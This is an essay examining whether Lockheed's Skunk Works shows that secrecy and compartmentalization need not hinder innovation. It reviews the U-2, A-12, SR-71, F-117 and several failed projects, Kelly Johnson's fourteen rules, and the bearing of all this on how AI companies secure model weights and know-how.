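# Does Lockheed's Skunk Works show that secrecy need not stifle innovation?

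## What is the dispute about secrecy and research, and why is the Skunk Works cited in it?

The Skunk Works, formally called Advanced Development Projects for much of its history, is an aircraft design group inside Lockheed, the American aerospace company that is now Lockheed Martin. It dates from 1943, when the US Army Air Corps wanted a jet fighter quickly and a Lockheed designer, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, took 23 engineers and 103 mechanics off other projects to build one. Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson as head of the group, gives Johnson's credo as "be quick, be quiet, be on time" in a memorial essay, *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works Legacy*, members of the first team had orders not to discuss the project with anyone outside it and to be careful how they answered the telephone. One of them, Irv Culver, answered it with "Skonk Works",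 after a foul-smelling place in a comic strip, and the name stuck. The group later built the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the F-117 stealth aircraft, all in secret.

Because of that record, the Skunk Works is often cited in a long argument about how research works. The Good Science Project, in an essay on contractors to the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, calls it an "all-time great R&D lab". In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) report broad agreement that organizations innovate more when their employees share ideas. If so, a group that hides its work, perhaps even from its own colleagues, ought to do worse. Yet intelligence and defense agencies that discourage sharing have produced satellites and new kinds of battery, and Joseph and Poznansky ask whether they innovate "because of secrecy, or in spite of it".

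The dispute over secrecy in research is older than the Skunk Works. In 1939, when a uranium chain reaction began to look possible, several physicists in the United States wanted to keep the results from Nazi Germany. Edward Teller, who argued for secrecy, recalled that Niels Bohr insisted "that secrecy must never be introduced into physics". Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay urging AI companies to tighten their security, reprints Teller's recollection. Three decades after that argument, Teller sat on a Pentagon task force that recommended leaving research and early development unclassified as a general rule.

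### Kinds of secrecy

"Secrecy" covers several quite different arrangements, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from using one word for all of them.

External secrecy hides work from people outside the organization, such as rivals, foreign states and the public, while internal secrecy hides it from colleagues, managers or overseers inside the organization. Organizations that want external secrecy tend to end up with some internal secrecy too. According to Joseph and Poznansky, this is because internal secrecy limits what foreign agents who get hired and leakers who take documents can reveal to what their jobs let them see.

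Compartmentalization divides an organization's work into compartments, which are groups of named people who are cleared for one body of information and may not share it outside the group. Under the need-to-know rule, people receive only the information their own task requires, whatever clearance they hold. A special access program, informally a "black" program, is a classified US program with access lists and controls beyond those for ordinary secret or top secret work. Perimeter security strictly controls who and what enters or leaves a site but lets the people inside exchange information freely.

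To see how these terms differ, suppose thirty engineers in a hangar are designing an aircraft whose existence nobody outside the firm suspects. That is external secrecy. Guards search everyone at the door, but any engineer inside can look at any drawing, so the project has perimeter security and no internal secrecy. If the manager then builds a wall between the work on the wing and the work on a radar-absorbing coating, and lists who may enter each side, the firm has two compartments. A wing engineer with a top secret clearance can find out how much the coating weighs but not what it is made of, because she can design the wing without knowing. This restriction is called need-to-know. If the Pentagon is the customer and adds its own access list and extra controls, the project is a special access program, whether or not the hangar is divided.

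Real facilities have such walls. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires separate rooms within a secure facility when compartmented programs share the building and some staff have access to only one of them.

The Skunk Works is hard to classify under these definitions. The 1943 team was a compartment in relation to the rest of Lockheed, because it kept its project from fellow employees. But members of a team can share everything with each other while keeping it from the rest of the company, so we can't infer from the order not to talk outside the team whether the engineers inside it could talk to each other.

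### The case against compartments

Need-to-know works only if somebody can tell in advance who needs what information. That is usually possible on a production line but often isn't in research, which is the basis of the case against compartments. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook written largely for officials who classify information at the US Department of Energy, observes that nobody can predict who will make the next important advance, when they will make it, or where the useful piece will come from. His examples are X-rays, which came to be used to treat cancer, and Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs, which eventually led to long-distance communication, although a security officer applying need-to-know would not have given Galvani's notes to telegraph engineers.

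Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs. If they are walled off in two rooms of five, only 20 pairs can still talk freely, and in five rooms of two, only 5 can. Most of the lost conversations would have come to nothing, but nobody knows which ones.

Secrecy also leads to duplicated work. A team that cannot see another team's results may solve a problem the other team has already solved, or spend months on an approach the other team has already found to be hopeless. Quist explains that scientists in open laboratories often learn about outside work from a "technological gatekeeper", a colleague who keeps up with it and passes on what matters. Under need-to-know rules, a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem with such a colleague even when both hold the same clearance and work for the same organization. Scientists must then rely on written reports, which are a poor substitute for conversation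 because they don't allow follow-up questions.

Errors also survive longer, because a classified report has few readers, and possibly none with the expertise to catch the mistake. Secrecy keeps away some of the people a program would most like to hire. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program, was already complaining about this in 1949. More recently, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers ordered to live somewhere remote would join a startup instead.

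These harms are hard to dismiss because the people who suffer them may never notice them. A researcher who lacks a crucial fact usually doesn't know she lacks it. The project finishes, perhaps even on time, and its files contain no record of the better idea that two people working separately would have had together.

Some of the Pentagon's scientific advisers have made the same complaint as scientists who dislike working for the military. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz and with Teller as a member, concluded that special access limits were "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs". Its members thought classification was most useful close to design and production, for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and that the Pentagon could usefully cut the volume of classified technical information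 by perhaps 90 percent. The Pentagon now accepts part of this argument. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) still restricts access to the minimum number of people necessary, but it also lets officials give cleared staff access to similar information in related programs, to help collaboration and innovation.

This evidence is mostly the judgment of experienced people, which deserves some weight, but they did not measure anything. The task force looked closely at only one special access program, Eighth Card, and decided that the restriction should never have applied. It also claimed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946. The lead may have grown, but many other things also changed in those years.

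A second problem, which matters more for the Skunk Works, is that much of the case against secrecy concerns external secrecy, which keeps information from outsiders. Scientists who stay away because they cannot publish would face the same ban in a laboratory where colleagues could discuss everything with each other. External secrecy also prevents the world's experts from reviewing the work. The lost conversations and the duplicated work within one organization come from compartments, which restrict what colleagues can tell each other.

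### The argument from the Skunk Works

Against all this, people point to the aircraft. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The Skunk Works operated in tight secrecy, and that secrecy included compartmentalization.
2. Under that secrecy it produced radically new aircraft, and produced them fast.
3. If compartmentalization crippled research, a group working under it could not have done this.
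4. Therefore compartmentalization does not cripple research.

The conclusion follows from the premises so long as the words keep the same meaning throughout, but some of them are ambiguous. "Compartmentalization" in premise 1 has to mean barriers among the people doing the work. If the group kept outsiders out but talked freely among themselves, its success is evidence only about the effects of keeping outsiders out. "Research" is also ambiguous. Building an aircraft is largely development engineering, which means working toward a stated specification using mostly understood principles. In exploratory research, nobody knows in advance either the answer or the most promising approach. The case against compartmentalization is strongest for exploratory research, so a critic could accept everything said about the aircraft and still maintain that compartmentalization harms that kind of work.

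The argument also depends on what "cripple" means. If it means "make success impossible", premise 3 is plainly true, but the conclusion contradicts a view that hardly anyone holds. Quist writes that classification slows progress, and the Defense Science Board qualified its claim with "more likely than not". If "cripple" means something like "slow down by a third", premise 3 is false, because a brilliant group slowed by a third may still beat everyone else.

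Three distinct claims often appear together: that secrecy is compatible with innovation, that it does little or no harm to innovation, and that it helps. Let *S* be what a group achieved under secrecy, and *O* what the same people would have achieved in the open, in the same years and with the same money and task. Secrecy is compatible with innovation if *S* is impressive, does little or no harm if *O* is at most slightly larger than *S*, and helps if *S* is larger than *O*.

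One success can establish compatibility, because that claim is only about *S*, which is a matter of record. The other claims are about the gap between *S* and *O*, and nobody has observed *O*. This is the problem of the missing counterfactual. If a secret team takes twenty months to build an aircraft, we can't tell from that record whether an open team would have needed fifteen months, twenty, or thirty. Estimating the gap requires comparing similar groups with and without compartments, or one group before and after its rules changed.

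Citing more famous successes would not settle the dispute, because of selection bias, the error of judging a whole class of cases by those that became known partly because of how they turned out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of a hundred secret groups succeed at hard problems, while fifteen of a hundred open groups succeed at similar ones. Someone who has heard only of the five secret successes would not know that the secret groups succeeded only a third as often.

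Secret work is unusually prone to this bias. A company has good reason to advertise the aircraft that flew, and secrecy makes it easier to hide those that didn't. Some failures do become public, such as the attempts Joseph and Poznansky mention to turn cats into listening devices and to spy by psychic powers, but outsiders can't tell how complete the list is. Rich notes that most of Johnson's technical reports were classified, and that most of those were still classified when Rich wrote. Classified successes can stay hidden too, so the bias doesn't always favor secrecy, but the known cases are still a poor sample of the whole.

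### Why AI companies face the question

An AI company has two kinds of technical secret. One is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, which are stored in files. The other is the know-how for building better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues illustrate the value of this know-how by noting that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Securing the computers is not enough to protect it, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey an important method, as they point out. They make compartmentalization the central principle of defense because it limits what any one insider can steal or accidentally reveal.

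They illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how her choices affect a secret training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. With formal compartments, she receives a summary that leaves out the techniques. At the strictest level, she does not even know who works on the recipe. The story is meant to show how little an attacker would then get from her computer. But compartments also mean that Dr. Chen can no longer spot something in the recipe that its designers missed, and the person writing her summary would not know to include a detail whose importance only she would see.

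The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong measures would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, but none could say by how much, and they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. A company that already hides its methods from rivals has accepted the drawbacks of external secrecy, so it needs to know how much more it would lose by restricting what its own researchers share with one another.

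One way to limit the harm to research is to restrict fewer people. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that the most extreme security for model weights would affect only small groups, since most work in a laboratory does not require direct access to the weights of its most advanced model. This approach is more promising for protecting weights than for protecting know-how, which is spread across code, documents and the memories of many researchers.

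## What did the Skunk Works build, how fast, and at what cost?

The argument from the Skunk Works starts with the claim that it built radically new aircraft quickly, which is true of its first jet fighter and the U-2 spy plane. But its most ambitious aircraft, the CIA's A-12, arrived about a year late and cost more than twice the original quotation, and other projects produced nothing usable.

| Project | Dates | Staff | Promised cost | Actual cost | Outcome |
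|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP-80 jet fighter | Airframe finished in 143 days, 1943; flew January 1944 | 23 engineers, 103 mechanics | – | – | Led to the P-80 |
| U-2 spy plane | Approved November 1954; flew August 1955; ready June 1956 | – | $22.5 million for 20, without engines | $19 million | Entered service |
| Suntan, hydrogen-fuelled spy plane | 1956 to 1959 | – | – | Over $100 million, by later estimates | Never flew |
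| A-12 spy plane | Contract February 1960; flew April 1962; ready November 1965; first mission May 1967 | 2,400 shop workers; nearly 8,000 at the peak, with variants | $96.6 million for 12, without engines | More than double | 29 missions |
| YF-12A interceptor | Ordered October 1962; flew August 1963 | Shared with the A-12 | – | – | Three aircraft, no service |
| D-21 drone | October 1962 to July 1971 | – | – | – | Four missions, none fully successful |
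| SR-71 spy plane | Ordered December 1962; flew December 1964; first mission March 1968 | Shared with the A-12 | – | – | Over 3,500 sorties |
| Have Blue, stealth demonstrator | Flew December 1977 | 340 | – | About $30 million for two | Both crashed, after proving the idea |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | Development from November 1978; flew June 1981 | 2,500 in development, 4,000 in production | – | About $45 million each | Entered service in 1983 |
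| DarkStar drone | Flew March 1996 | – | $10 million each for the 11th to 20th | – | Crashed on its second flight; ended 1999 |
| Unnamed classified aircraft program | Losses public since 2021 | – | Fixed price, secret | $1.8 billion in losses by autumn 2025 | Still secret |

### The early aircraft

The XP-80, the prototype of the P-80 fighter, gave the group its reputation for speed. Johnson's team finished the airframe in November 1943, after 143 days, and the aircraft flew two months later. But Britain supplied the engine, and the team built only one prototype. Lockheed then had to enlarge the design for a more powerful American engine, and the P-80 reached Europe too late to fight in the Second World War.

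The U-2 is a stronger example because it was ready on the original timetable. In November 1954 a panel of scientists under Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, proposed that the CIA build and deploy a high-altitude spy plane within 20 months for $22 million. President Eisenhower agreed that month. According to *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), Johnson promised a first flight by 2 August 1955, and his engineers were soon working 65 hours a week. The first U-2 flew in early August, and the aircraft was ready for operations in June 1956, 19 months after Eisenhower's approval.

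The U-2 also came in under budget. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University that obtains declassified documents, reports that the contract allowed $22.5 million for 20 aircraft and that Lockheed delivered them for $18,977,597, including $1.9 million in profit. That is about 16 percent below the contract price and less than $1 million per aircraft. The full cost of a working U-2 was higher because the Air Force supplied the engines and the CIA paid for the cameras separately.

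Johnson saved much of the time and money by simplifying the aircraft and reusing existing technology. The U-2 used a jet engine already in production for bombers, and its wing and tail attachments were borrowed from gliders. He designed the airframe for the stresses of a transport aircraft, which are much lower than those of a combat aircraft. The Air Force already had a rival design under way, the Bell X-16, with two engines and an armored, pressurized cockpit. Air Force engineers considered it more airworthy, but Bell did not expect to finish its prototype until the spring of 1956. The U-2 was ready sooner partly because the CIA accepted a fragile, single-purpose aircraft, and three fatal crashes followed in 1956 alone.

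CIA officers had expected the U-2 to fly safely over the Soviet Union for two years at most. Soviet radar tracked it from the first mission, and in May 1960 the Soviets shot one down and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers.

### The A-12, a harder test

The CIA wanted the A-12 to replace the U-2. It had to cruise at Mach 3.2, or 3.2 times the speed of sound, at around 90,000 feet. It also had to have a small radar cross-section, meaning that it reflected little radar back to the receiver. No aircraft in service came close to meeting all these requirements.

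Lockheed had to compete for the contract with Convair, another American aircraft maker. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach's *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (1992), in August 1959 Lockheed bid $96.6 million for twelve aircraft without engines, and Convair bid $121.6 million. Convair's design had the smaller radar cross-section, and some of the CIA's representatives preferred it. The Air Force members of the selection panel won them over by pointing out that Convair's B-58 bomber had run late and over budget, while Lockheed had delivered the U-2 on time and for less than the agreed price. Lockheed later ran late and over budget on the new contract.

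Lockheed first promised an A-12 for May 1961, then for August. That July, Johnson wrote in his log that the team was "having a horrible time building the first airplane". The aircraft made its official first flight on 30 April 1962, nearly a year behind the original plan, according to *Archangel*, a CIA history of the A-12 (Robarge, 2012).

The A-12 took much longer to develop than the date of its first flight suggests. The first A-12 flew with substitute engines that limited it to Mach 1.6. An A-12 first reached Mach 3 in July 1963, and seven months later one held its design speed for ten minutes. By early 1965 the fleet had logged 1,234 flights and almost 1,745 hours, but only about 13 of those hours were at Mach 3 or faster. The CIA declared the aircraft ready for operations in November 1965, more than five and a half years after signing the contract.

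### Why the A-12 ran late

Much of the trouble came from titanium. Air friction at Mach 3.2 heats most of an aircraft's skin to 500 or 600 degrees Fahrenheit, too hot for aluminum, and steel would have been too heavy. Johnson chose a titanium alloy that was about as strong as stainless steel at half the weight. It broke ordinary drills and tools, so Lockheed had to devise new ones. Wing panels spot-welded in summer failed within seven weeks, while those welded in winter lasted indefinitely. Troubleshooters traced the difference to the water supply in Burbank, California, which contained heavy doses of chlorine in summer to control algae. They also found that cadmium from plated wrenches was weakening bolts until the heads fell off in the heat.

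Early deliveries of titanium were so poor that Lockheed rejected 95 percent of them according to Robarge, or up to 80 percent according to Pedlow and Welzenbach. The supply problems ended only in 1961, after officials at the supplier, Titanium Metals Corporation, learned what the metal was for and how urgently the government wanted it. Need-to-know rules seem to have prolonged the problems, since the people making the metal had not known its purpose for about a year. But they learned the purpose and the urgency together, so the supplier may instead have worked harder because the government was behind the order.

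The engines caused the longest delay. Pratt & Whitney had designed the J58 engine for a Navy aircraft that never went into service, and it had to rework nearly every part to withstand the heat. In mid-1961 its overspending threatened to stop the project until the Navy contributed $38 million. A movable cone, or "spike", in front of each engine slowed and compressed the incoming air. Without it, the engines would have produced only about a fifth of the power the A-12 needed. At high speed the shock wave in the inlet could jump out of place and jerk the aircraft sideways hard enough to smash the pilot's head against the cockpit. Lockheed's engineers were still working on the inlet in March 1965, after more than 10,000 wind-tunnel tests.

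Three decades after the A-12 program, Skunk Works engineer Nicolai (1997) recommended in *Skunk Works Lessons Learned* against developing new equipment alongside a new aircraft, and listed engines among the items that most often drive up cost and delay. The U-2 was consistent with this advice because it used an existing engine. The A-12 program could not have followed it, because Lockheed and its suppliers had to develop the engine, fuel, lubricants, sealants and metalworking methods at the same time.

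Lockheed also had to keep changing the aircraft to meet radar requirements. To pass the CIA's radar tests, it altered the aircraft's shape, which lowered its maximum altitude. Johnson then had to remove 1,000 pounds of weight and add 2,000 pounds of fuel to regain the altitude. In 1963, after studying a new Soviet radar, the CIA ordered Lockheed to rebuild the sharp edges along the body, a change that Robarge calls expensive and, as it turned out, undesirable.

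Carelessness caused some of the delay. Workers dropped bolts, pens and metal shavings during assembly, which damaged the engines, and by July 1963 crews had removed 18 engines because of the debris. Lockheed eventually put the workers in coveralls without breast pockets. In December 1965 an A-12 crashed less than 30 seconds after takeoff because an electrician had crossed two sets of wires. When Johnson went to the test site that year to find out what was wrong, he blamed a third of the problems on "bum engineering".

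The A-12 was the closest of the group's early projects to exploratory research. It was still development engineering because the goal was fixed, but nobody could have known in 1959 that the summer water supply would ruin the welds. Most of the cost and schedule promises failed where the engineers had the most to discover.

### How much the A-12 cost

The February 1960 contract let the CIA and Lockheed revise the price, and they revised it repeatedly. By October 1961 costs had reached $136 million and were still rising. The CIA cut its order from twelve aircraft to ten and accepted a total price of $161.2 million. The price per aircraft had doubled, from $8.05 million to $16.12 million, before any A-12 had flown.

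In November 1963, CIA director John McCone told President Johnson that the program had spent $400 million and needed $300 million more. That $700 million total isn't directly comparable with the original $96.6 million. Robarge explains that it covered fifteen aircraft that the CIA and the Air Force had ordered, including two that would carry drones. At about $47 million per aircraft, it probably also included engines and other development costs that Lockheed's quotation left out. The doubling by 1961 is the fairer measure of how far Lockheed missed its price, although the overrun kept growing after that.

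Six of the fifteen aircraft crashed, killing three crew members. Albert "Bud" Wheelon, who ran the CIA's science and technology directorate, later said the program had hurt the agency's reputation for doing things cheaply and quickly.

The A-12 then waited another eighteen months for a mission, through no fault of Lockheed's, because a White House committee turned down five CIA requests to deploy it, mainly for fear of the political consequences. It flew its first mission, over North Vietnam, on 31 May 1967, and the fleet completed 29 missions over Southeast Asia and North Korea before the government retired it in 1968. The CIA had ordered the aircraft for flights over the Soviet Union, but it never made one, because satellites were taking the photographs by then and Soviet radar could now track it. Robarge judges the A-12 a categorical success as engineering but finds its intelligence record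 less striking, partly because the breakthroughs took longer than anyone had expected.

### From the A-12 to the SR-71

The Air Force got more use out of the design than the CIA did. In December 1962, before an A-12 had reached Mach 3, the Air Force ordered six of a longer two-seat version that became the SR-71, and it ordered 25 more in August 1963. Fully loaded, the SR-71 was about 15,000 pounds heavier than the A-12. It flew somewhat slower and lower, but it had a longer range and more kinds of sensors. The two aircraft competed over the Mississippi River in 1967, with inconclusive results. The A-12 took better photographs, but the SR-71 gathered kinds of intelligence that the A-12 could not.

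The SR-71 flew more than 3,500 sorties between 1968 and 1989, and no enemy ever shot one down. It was a modified A-12, and its success depended on the CIA's slow, expensive work to develop that aircraft's metal, engines and inlets. Counting the SR-71 as a separate, quick success leaves out most of its cost. The YF-12A, a fighter from the same family, was a failure. The Air Force had considered buying up to 100, but Lockheed built three, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ended the program in 1968 to save money.

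### How small was the team?

The popular image of the Skunk Works as a handful of people in a shed comes from the 23 engineers of 1943, and it is fairly accurate for the early design stages. The group numbered about 50 in the spring of 1959, when it began building a full-size model of the A-12 for radar tests. But once it had to manufacture the aircraft, about 2,400 machinists, mechanics and fabricators worked on the project, and at the production peak in the mid-1960s nearly 8,000 workers were turning out one A-12 or variant each month.

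The stealth program grew in the same way. It began with Have Blue, a pair of small test aircraft built to show that an airplane could be almost invisible to radar. Rich puts their cost at about $30 million. The first flew in December 1977. Both later crashed, but by then the radar tests had persuaded the Air Force to order a combat version, the F-117. Nicolai puts the peak number of direct Skunk Works employees at 340 for Have Blue, 2,500 for the full-scale development of the F-117 and 4,000 for its production. Another 1,200 supported the aircraft in service.

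Even Have Blue employed almost three times as many people as the 126 engineers and mechanics of the XP-80, and F-117 production employed more than thirty times as many. Nicolai describes these numbers as relatively small, which they may have been for that kind of aircraft, but he doesn't compare them with the staff of a similar ordinary program, and he wrote as an employee of the company. The F-117's workforce was large, but he reports that its management team had only 20 to 30 people.

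In a workforce of 4,000, most people will never meet most of the others, whatever the security rules. The successes of the smallest teams are therefore weak evidence about the effects of restricting information among thousands of people.

### Three failures

In 1956, as the U-2 was entering service, the Air Force began funding Suntan, a proposed spy plane that would run on liquid hydrogen. Hydrogen holds far more energy than jet fuel for the same weight, but it takes up a lot of space even as a liquid, so the tanks filled most of the fuselage. Johnson concluded that the aircraft could not fly far enough and had almost no room for more fuel. He advised the Air Force to stop, and it ended the project in 1959 before any aircraft had flown. Later estimates put the cost at more than $100 million, several times what the CIA had paid Lockheed for twenty U-2s. Pratt & Whitney drew on its hydrogen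 work from the project to build a successful rocket engine.

The D-21 drone was less successful. In October 1962 the CIA asked the Skunk Works to study an unmanned aircraft that could photograph places too dangerous for pilots. It would launch at high speed from the back of a modified A-12, fly more than 3,000 miles at over Mach 3.3, eject its film for another aircraft to catch, and destroy itself. Lockheed built 38 of them. On the fourth test, in July 1966, a drone hit its launch aircraft just after separating from it, and Ray Torick, the launch officer, died in the crash. Johnson ended launches from the A-12. The Air Force then dropped the drones from B-52 bombers and sent four over China from November 1969. None of the four missions completely succeeded, and the Air Force gave up in July 1971, almost nine years after the CIA's request. The A-12 had taken less time to go from contract to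 first mission.

DarkStar was a stealthy reconnaissance drone. The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, set a price of $10 million each for the eleventh to twentieth aircraft. The rest of the specification fit on a single page and asked for the best altitude, endurance and stealth that the money would buy. In September 1997 Nicolai listed DarkStar beside the U-2 and the SR-71 among the aerospace industry's most significant achievements, although it had flown only twice and had crashed on the second flight, in April 1996. A redesigned version flew in 1998, but the Pentagon canceled the program early the next year. Nicolai could not have known about the cancellation, but he wrote after the crash, so a company's list of its own achievements is weak evidence that a project succeeded.

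Some of these failures count against the group more than others. On Suntan, an engineer gave up on a bad idea early enough to save some of the money. The D-21 program continued for five years after its fatal accident, largely because the Air Force insisted. DarkStar crashed, but it was a cheap experiment, and experiments carry that risk. Still, any fair count of the group's results has to include all three, and people who cite the Skunk Works as proof that secrecy does no harm rarely mention them.

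### Recent losses on a secret program

Since 2021 Lockheed Martin has reported a series of losses on classified work in its aeronautics division, which includes the Skunk Works. These are "reach-forward" losses, meaning that when the company expects a contract to cost more than it will bring in, it records the whole expected shortfall at once. Government Executive (2021) reported the first, $225 million on an undisclosed aircraft project. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed hit by $2B in charges on 2 classified programs* (2025) reports another $555 million for 2024. The second program in that headline, with losses of $1.4 billion, belonged to the missile division, so it should not count toward the Skunk Works.

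The biggest aeronautics loss came in July 2025. Lockheed Martin (2025) recorded a further $950 million and blamed design, integration and testing problems that had affected the schedule and costs more than it had previously estimated. Its announcement called the work only the "Aeronautics Classified Program" and did not name the Skunk Works. That link comes from the press. Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Flags $1.6 Billion in Charges as New CFO Digs Deep* (2025) attributed it to the company, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed CEO Pitches F-35 Upgrade as ‘Bridge’ to F-47* also described the program as a classified Skunk Works project. Because the two outlets agree, the link is probably right.

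Published totals for the program's losses differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported more than $2.1 billion, while Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Takes Fixed Price, Production Lot Charges on “P958” Program* found $1.8 billion in the company's filing for the third quarter of 2025. The lower figure is more credible, because the magazine seems to have added the $555 million from 2024 to all $1.6 billion of the July losses, more than $600 million of which came from helicopter contracts for Canada and Turkey. The aeronautics losses of 2021, 2024 and 2025 add up to $1.73 billion, which is close to the figure in the filing and suggests that they all belong to one program. The losses had apparently stopped by the second quarter of 2026, for which Lockheed Martin's *Form 8-K* (2026) reported a $760 million operating profit in aeronautics and no new loss on the program.

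According to Breaking Defense (2025), the contract has a fixed price, so Lockheed Martin has to cover most of what it spends beyond the agreed sum. Nicolai warned against such contracts in 1997, writing that every fixed-price development contract the US government awarded in the early 1980s had either ended early or lost the contractor money. On the A-12, by contrast, the CIA agreed to revise the price and paid for the overrun. A loss of $1.8 billion therefore doesn't prove that the group now performs worse than it did in the 1960s, because the terms of the contract determine whether an overrun appears in a company's accounts or in a secret government budget.

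### What the missing failures could change

The public knows about the recent losses only because Lockheed Martin has shareholders and must tell them about large losses. The company still has not said what the aircraft is. If the government had agreed to pay the extra costs, as it did for the A-12, outsiders might have learned nothing.

During the A-12 program, officials hid failures. When the first A-12 crashed in May 1963, the CIA told the press that it was an F-105, an ordinary Air Force fighter. No news of the second or third crash got out. After the fourth, which killed the pilot Walter Ray, the Air Force announced that an SR-71 was missing. A safety record compiled from newspapers in 1967 would have attributed none of these crashes to the A-12. Secrecy also hid good news. The CIA blacked out the U-2's costs when it published its history in 1998, so the Skunk Works' best financial result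 was not officially confirmed until 2013.

Some conclusions hold even if the Skunk Works had failures that are still secret. The U-2 entered service in 19 months and came in under budget. The same group, under the same leader, missed its schedule and doubled its price on the A-12, when the technology was new.

The group's success rate is much less certain. Of the XP-80, U-2, Suntan, A-12, YF-12A, D-21, SR-71, Have Blue, F-117 and DarkStar, six either reached service or demonstrated what they were built to demonstrate. Five more failures that remain secret would lower the rate from six in ten to six in fifteen, though secret successes would raise it. Any secret failures are more likely to be early studies and small prototypes than large programs, because a project with thousands of workers is hard to hide for decades. The public record is therefore least complete for small, speculative projects,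 which most resemble exploratory research, where the effect of secrecy is most disputed.

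## How much secrecy was there inside the Skunk Works, and what did it cost?

The argument from the Skunk Works depends on whether secrecy limited communication among the people doing the work. Kelly Johnson wrote fourteen rules for running the group, which Lockheed Martin says it still uses. Only one concerns secrecy, and it deals with outsiders. Engineers and mechanics on the same project seem to have talked freely. Secrecy limited communication between each project and everyone outside it, and the group's own leaders complained about the problems this caused.

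### Johnson's fourteen rules

Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* lists the rules in Johnson's order. The table sorts them by function.

| Function | Rules | What Johnson wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1 | A manager with almost complete control, who reports to a division president or higher |
| Staffing | 2, 3, 14 | Small project offices at the contractor and the customer; 10 to 25 percent of the usual staff; pay that does not depend on how many people someone supervises |
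| Paperwork | 4, 5, 10 | Simple drawings that are easy to change; few reports; specifications agreed before the contract |
| Money | 6, 7, 11 | Monthly cost reviews that look ahead to the end of the program; more freedom in choosing subcontractors; funding that arrives on time |
| Testing | 8, 9 | No duplicated inspections; a contractor that flies its own aircraft first |
| Trust | 12 | Daily contact between contractor and customer |
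| Access | 13 | Strict control of outsiders' access to the project and its staff |

A few rules could go in another row, but only rule 13 is plainly about security. Rule 3 comes closest. In it, Johnson asked that the number of people connected with a project be restricted "in an almost vicious manner". This would help security because fewer people would know the secret, but Nicolai, who added a short explanation to each rule in 1997, defended the rule as a way to control bureaucracy.

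Nicolai gave a more surprising explanation of rule 13. He called the control of outsiders "a cost avoidance measure" and made it the program manager's job even when the customer demands no security. He didn't spell out how keeping people away saves money, but a Ben Rich story retold in Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024) suggests one way. The Skunk Works developed the JetStar, a small passenger jet, in eight months with 55 engineers. Modifying it for the Navy was only a little more complicated but took 27 months. Rich hinted at the reason by noting that six visitors had come to inspect the mock-up of the original, while the Navy sent 300 to a similar meeting. On this reading, rule 13 would make sense even for an aircraft with no secrets.

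In rule 12, Johnson asked for mutual trust and daily contact with the customer's project office. Nicolai reports that the Air Force and Lockheed discussed problems daily on the F-117 program and held formal reviews every six weeks to three months. None of the fourteen rules calls for barriers among the people working on a project.

### Inside a project

Rich's memoir *Skunk Works* (Janos and Rich, 1994), written with Leo Janos, describes how the group worked day to day while building Have Blue, the small stealth demonstrator. The Good Science Project reprints the passage. Designers spent at least a third of their day on the shop floor, and two or three shop workers were usually in the design room discussing a problem. The specialists in weight, structures, design and flight testing sat "two feet apart". Senior shop workers told designers directly when a drawing would not work.

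This exchange took place under very strict external secrecy. War on the Rocks reports that work on stealth became a closely guarded secret in 1977, the year Have Blue first flew, and quotes Rich describing the secrecy around the later F-117 as "the tightest security lid since the atomic bomb". Even so, the structures specialist evidently did not have to hide his work from the person at the next desk.

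Johnson had wanted this arrangement before the Skunk Works existed. He recalled pestering Lockheed's executives for a department where designers and shop workers could deal with each other directly, without other departments in between. He also kept his purchasing agent informed, so the agent understood why materials were urgent. The A-12's titanium makers were not kept informed in the same way.

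Johnson also encouraged criticism. In his memorial essay, Rich recalls that Johnson urged the staff to ask many questions and expected them to report their mistakes to him immediately. Johnson also had a standing 25-cent bet with anyone who disagreed with him, and he occasionally lost. Errors were therefore less likely to last, since many people could look at a drawing and had some encouragement to object.

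Nicolai similarly reports that managers could see all the plans and schedules and understood how their own part contributed to the whole. The program's leaders met formally every week, and managers formed special teams to deal with critical problems. A strict need-to-know rule would have made this harder.

This evidence is limited, because a manager could learn from a schedule when the radar-absorbing coating would be ready without learning the recipe. Nicolai was also writing about managers, who were a small fraction of the 4,000 people on F-117 production. Congress had created the Moynihan Commission to study government secrecy, and the commission's *Rethinking Classification* (1997) described subcompartments within some special access programs (SAPs), or "SAPs within SAPs", that kept staff from seeing all of their own program. It did not specify whether any Skunk Works program had them,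 so the F-117 program may have been more divided than Have Blue.

### The walls around each project

Johnson's Skunk Works kept secrets from the rest of Lockheed, sometimes including executives. In the early 1970s, when Northrop tried to hire Rich to start a similar group, Johnson warned Rich that it would fail. He said most managements distrust an independent operation in which they are "kept in the dark because of security", and he admitted that a few people at Lockheed resented the Skunk Works.

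Secrecy between customers was just as strict. Rich's memoir describes a Navy project that the Skunk Works had to hide from an Air Force general in the same building. The general presumably had a high clearance, but he was not on the Navy's access list.

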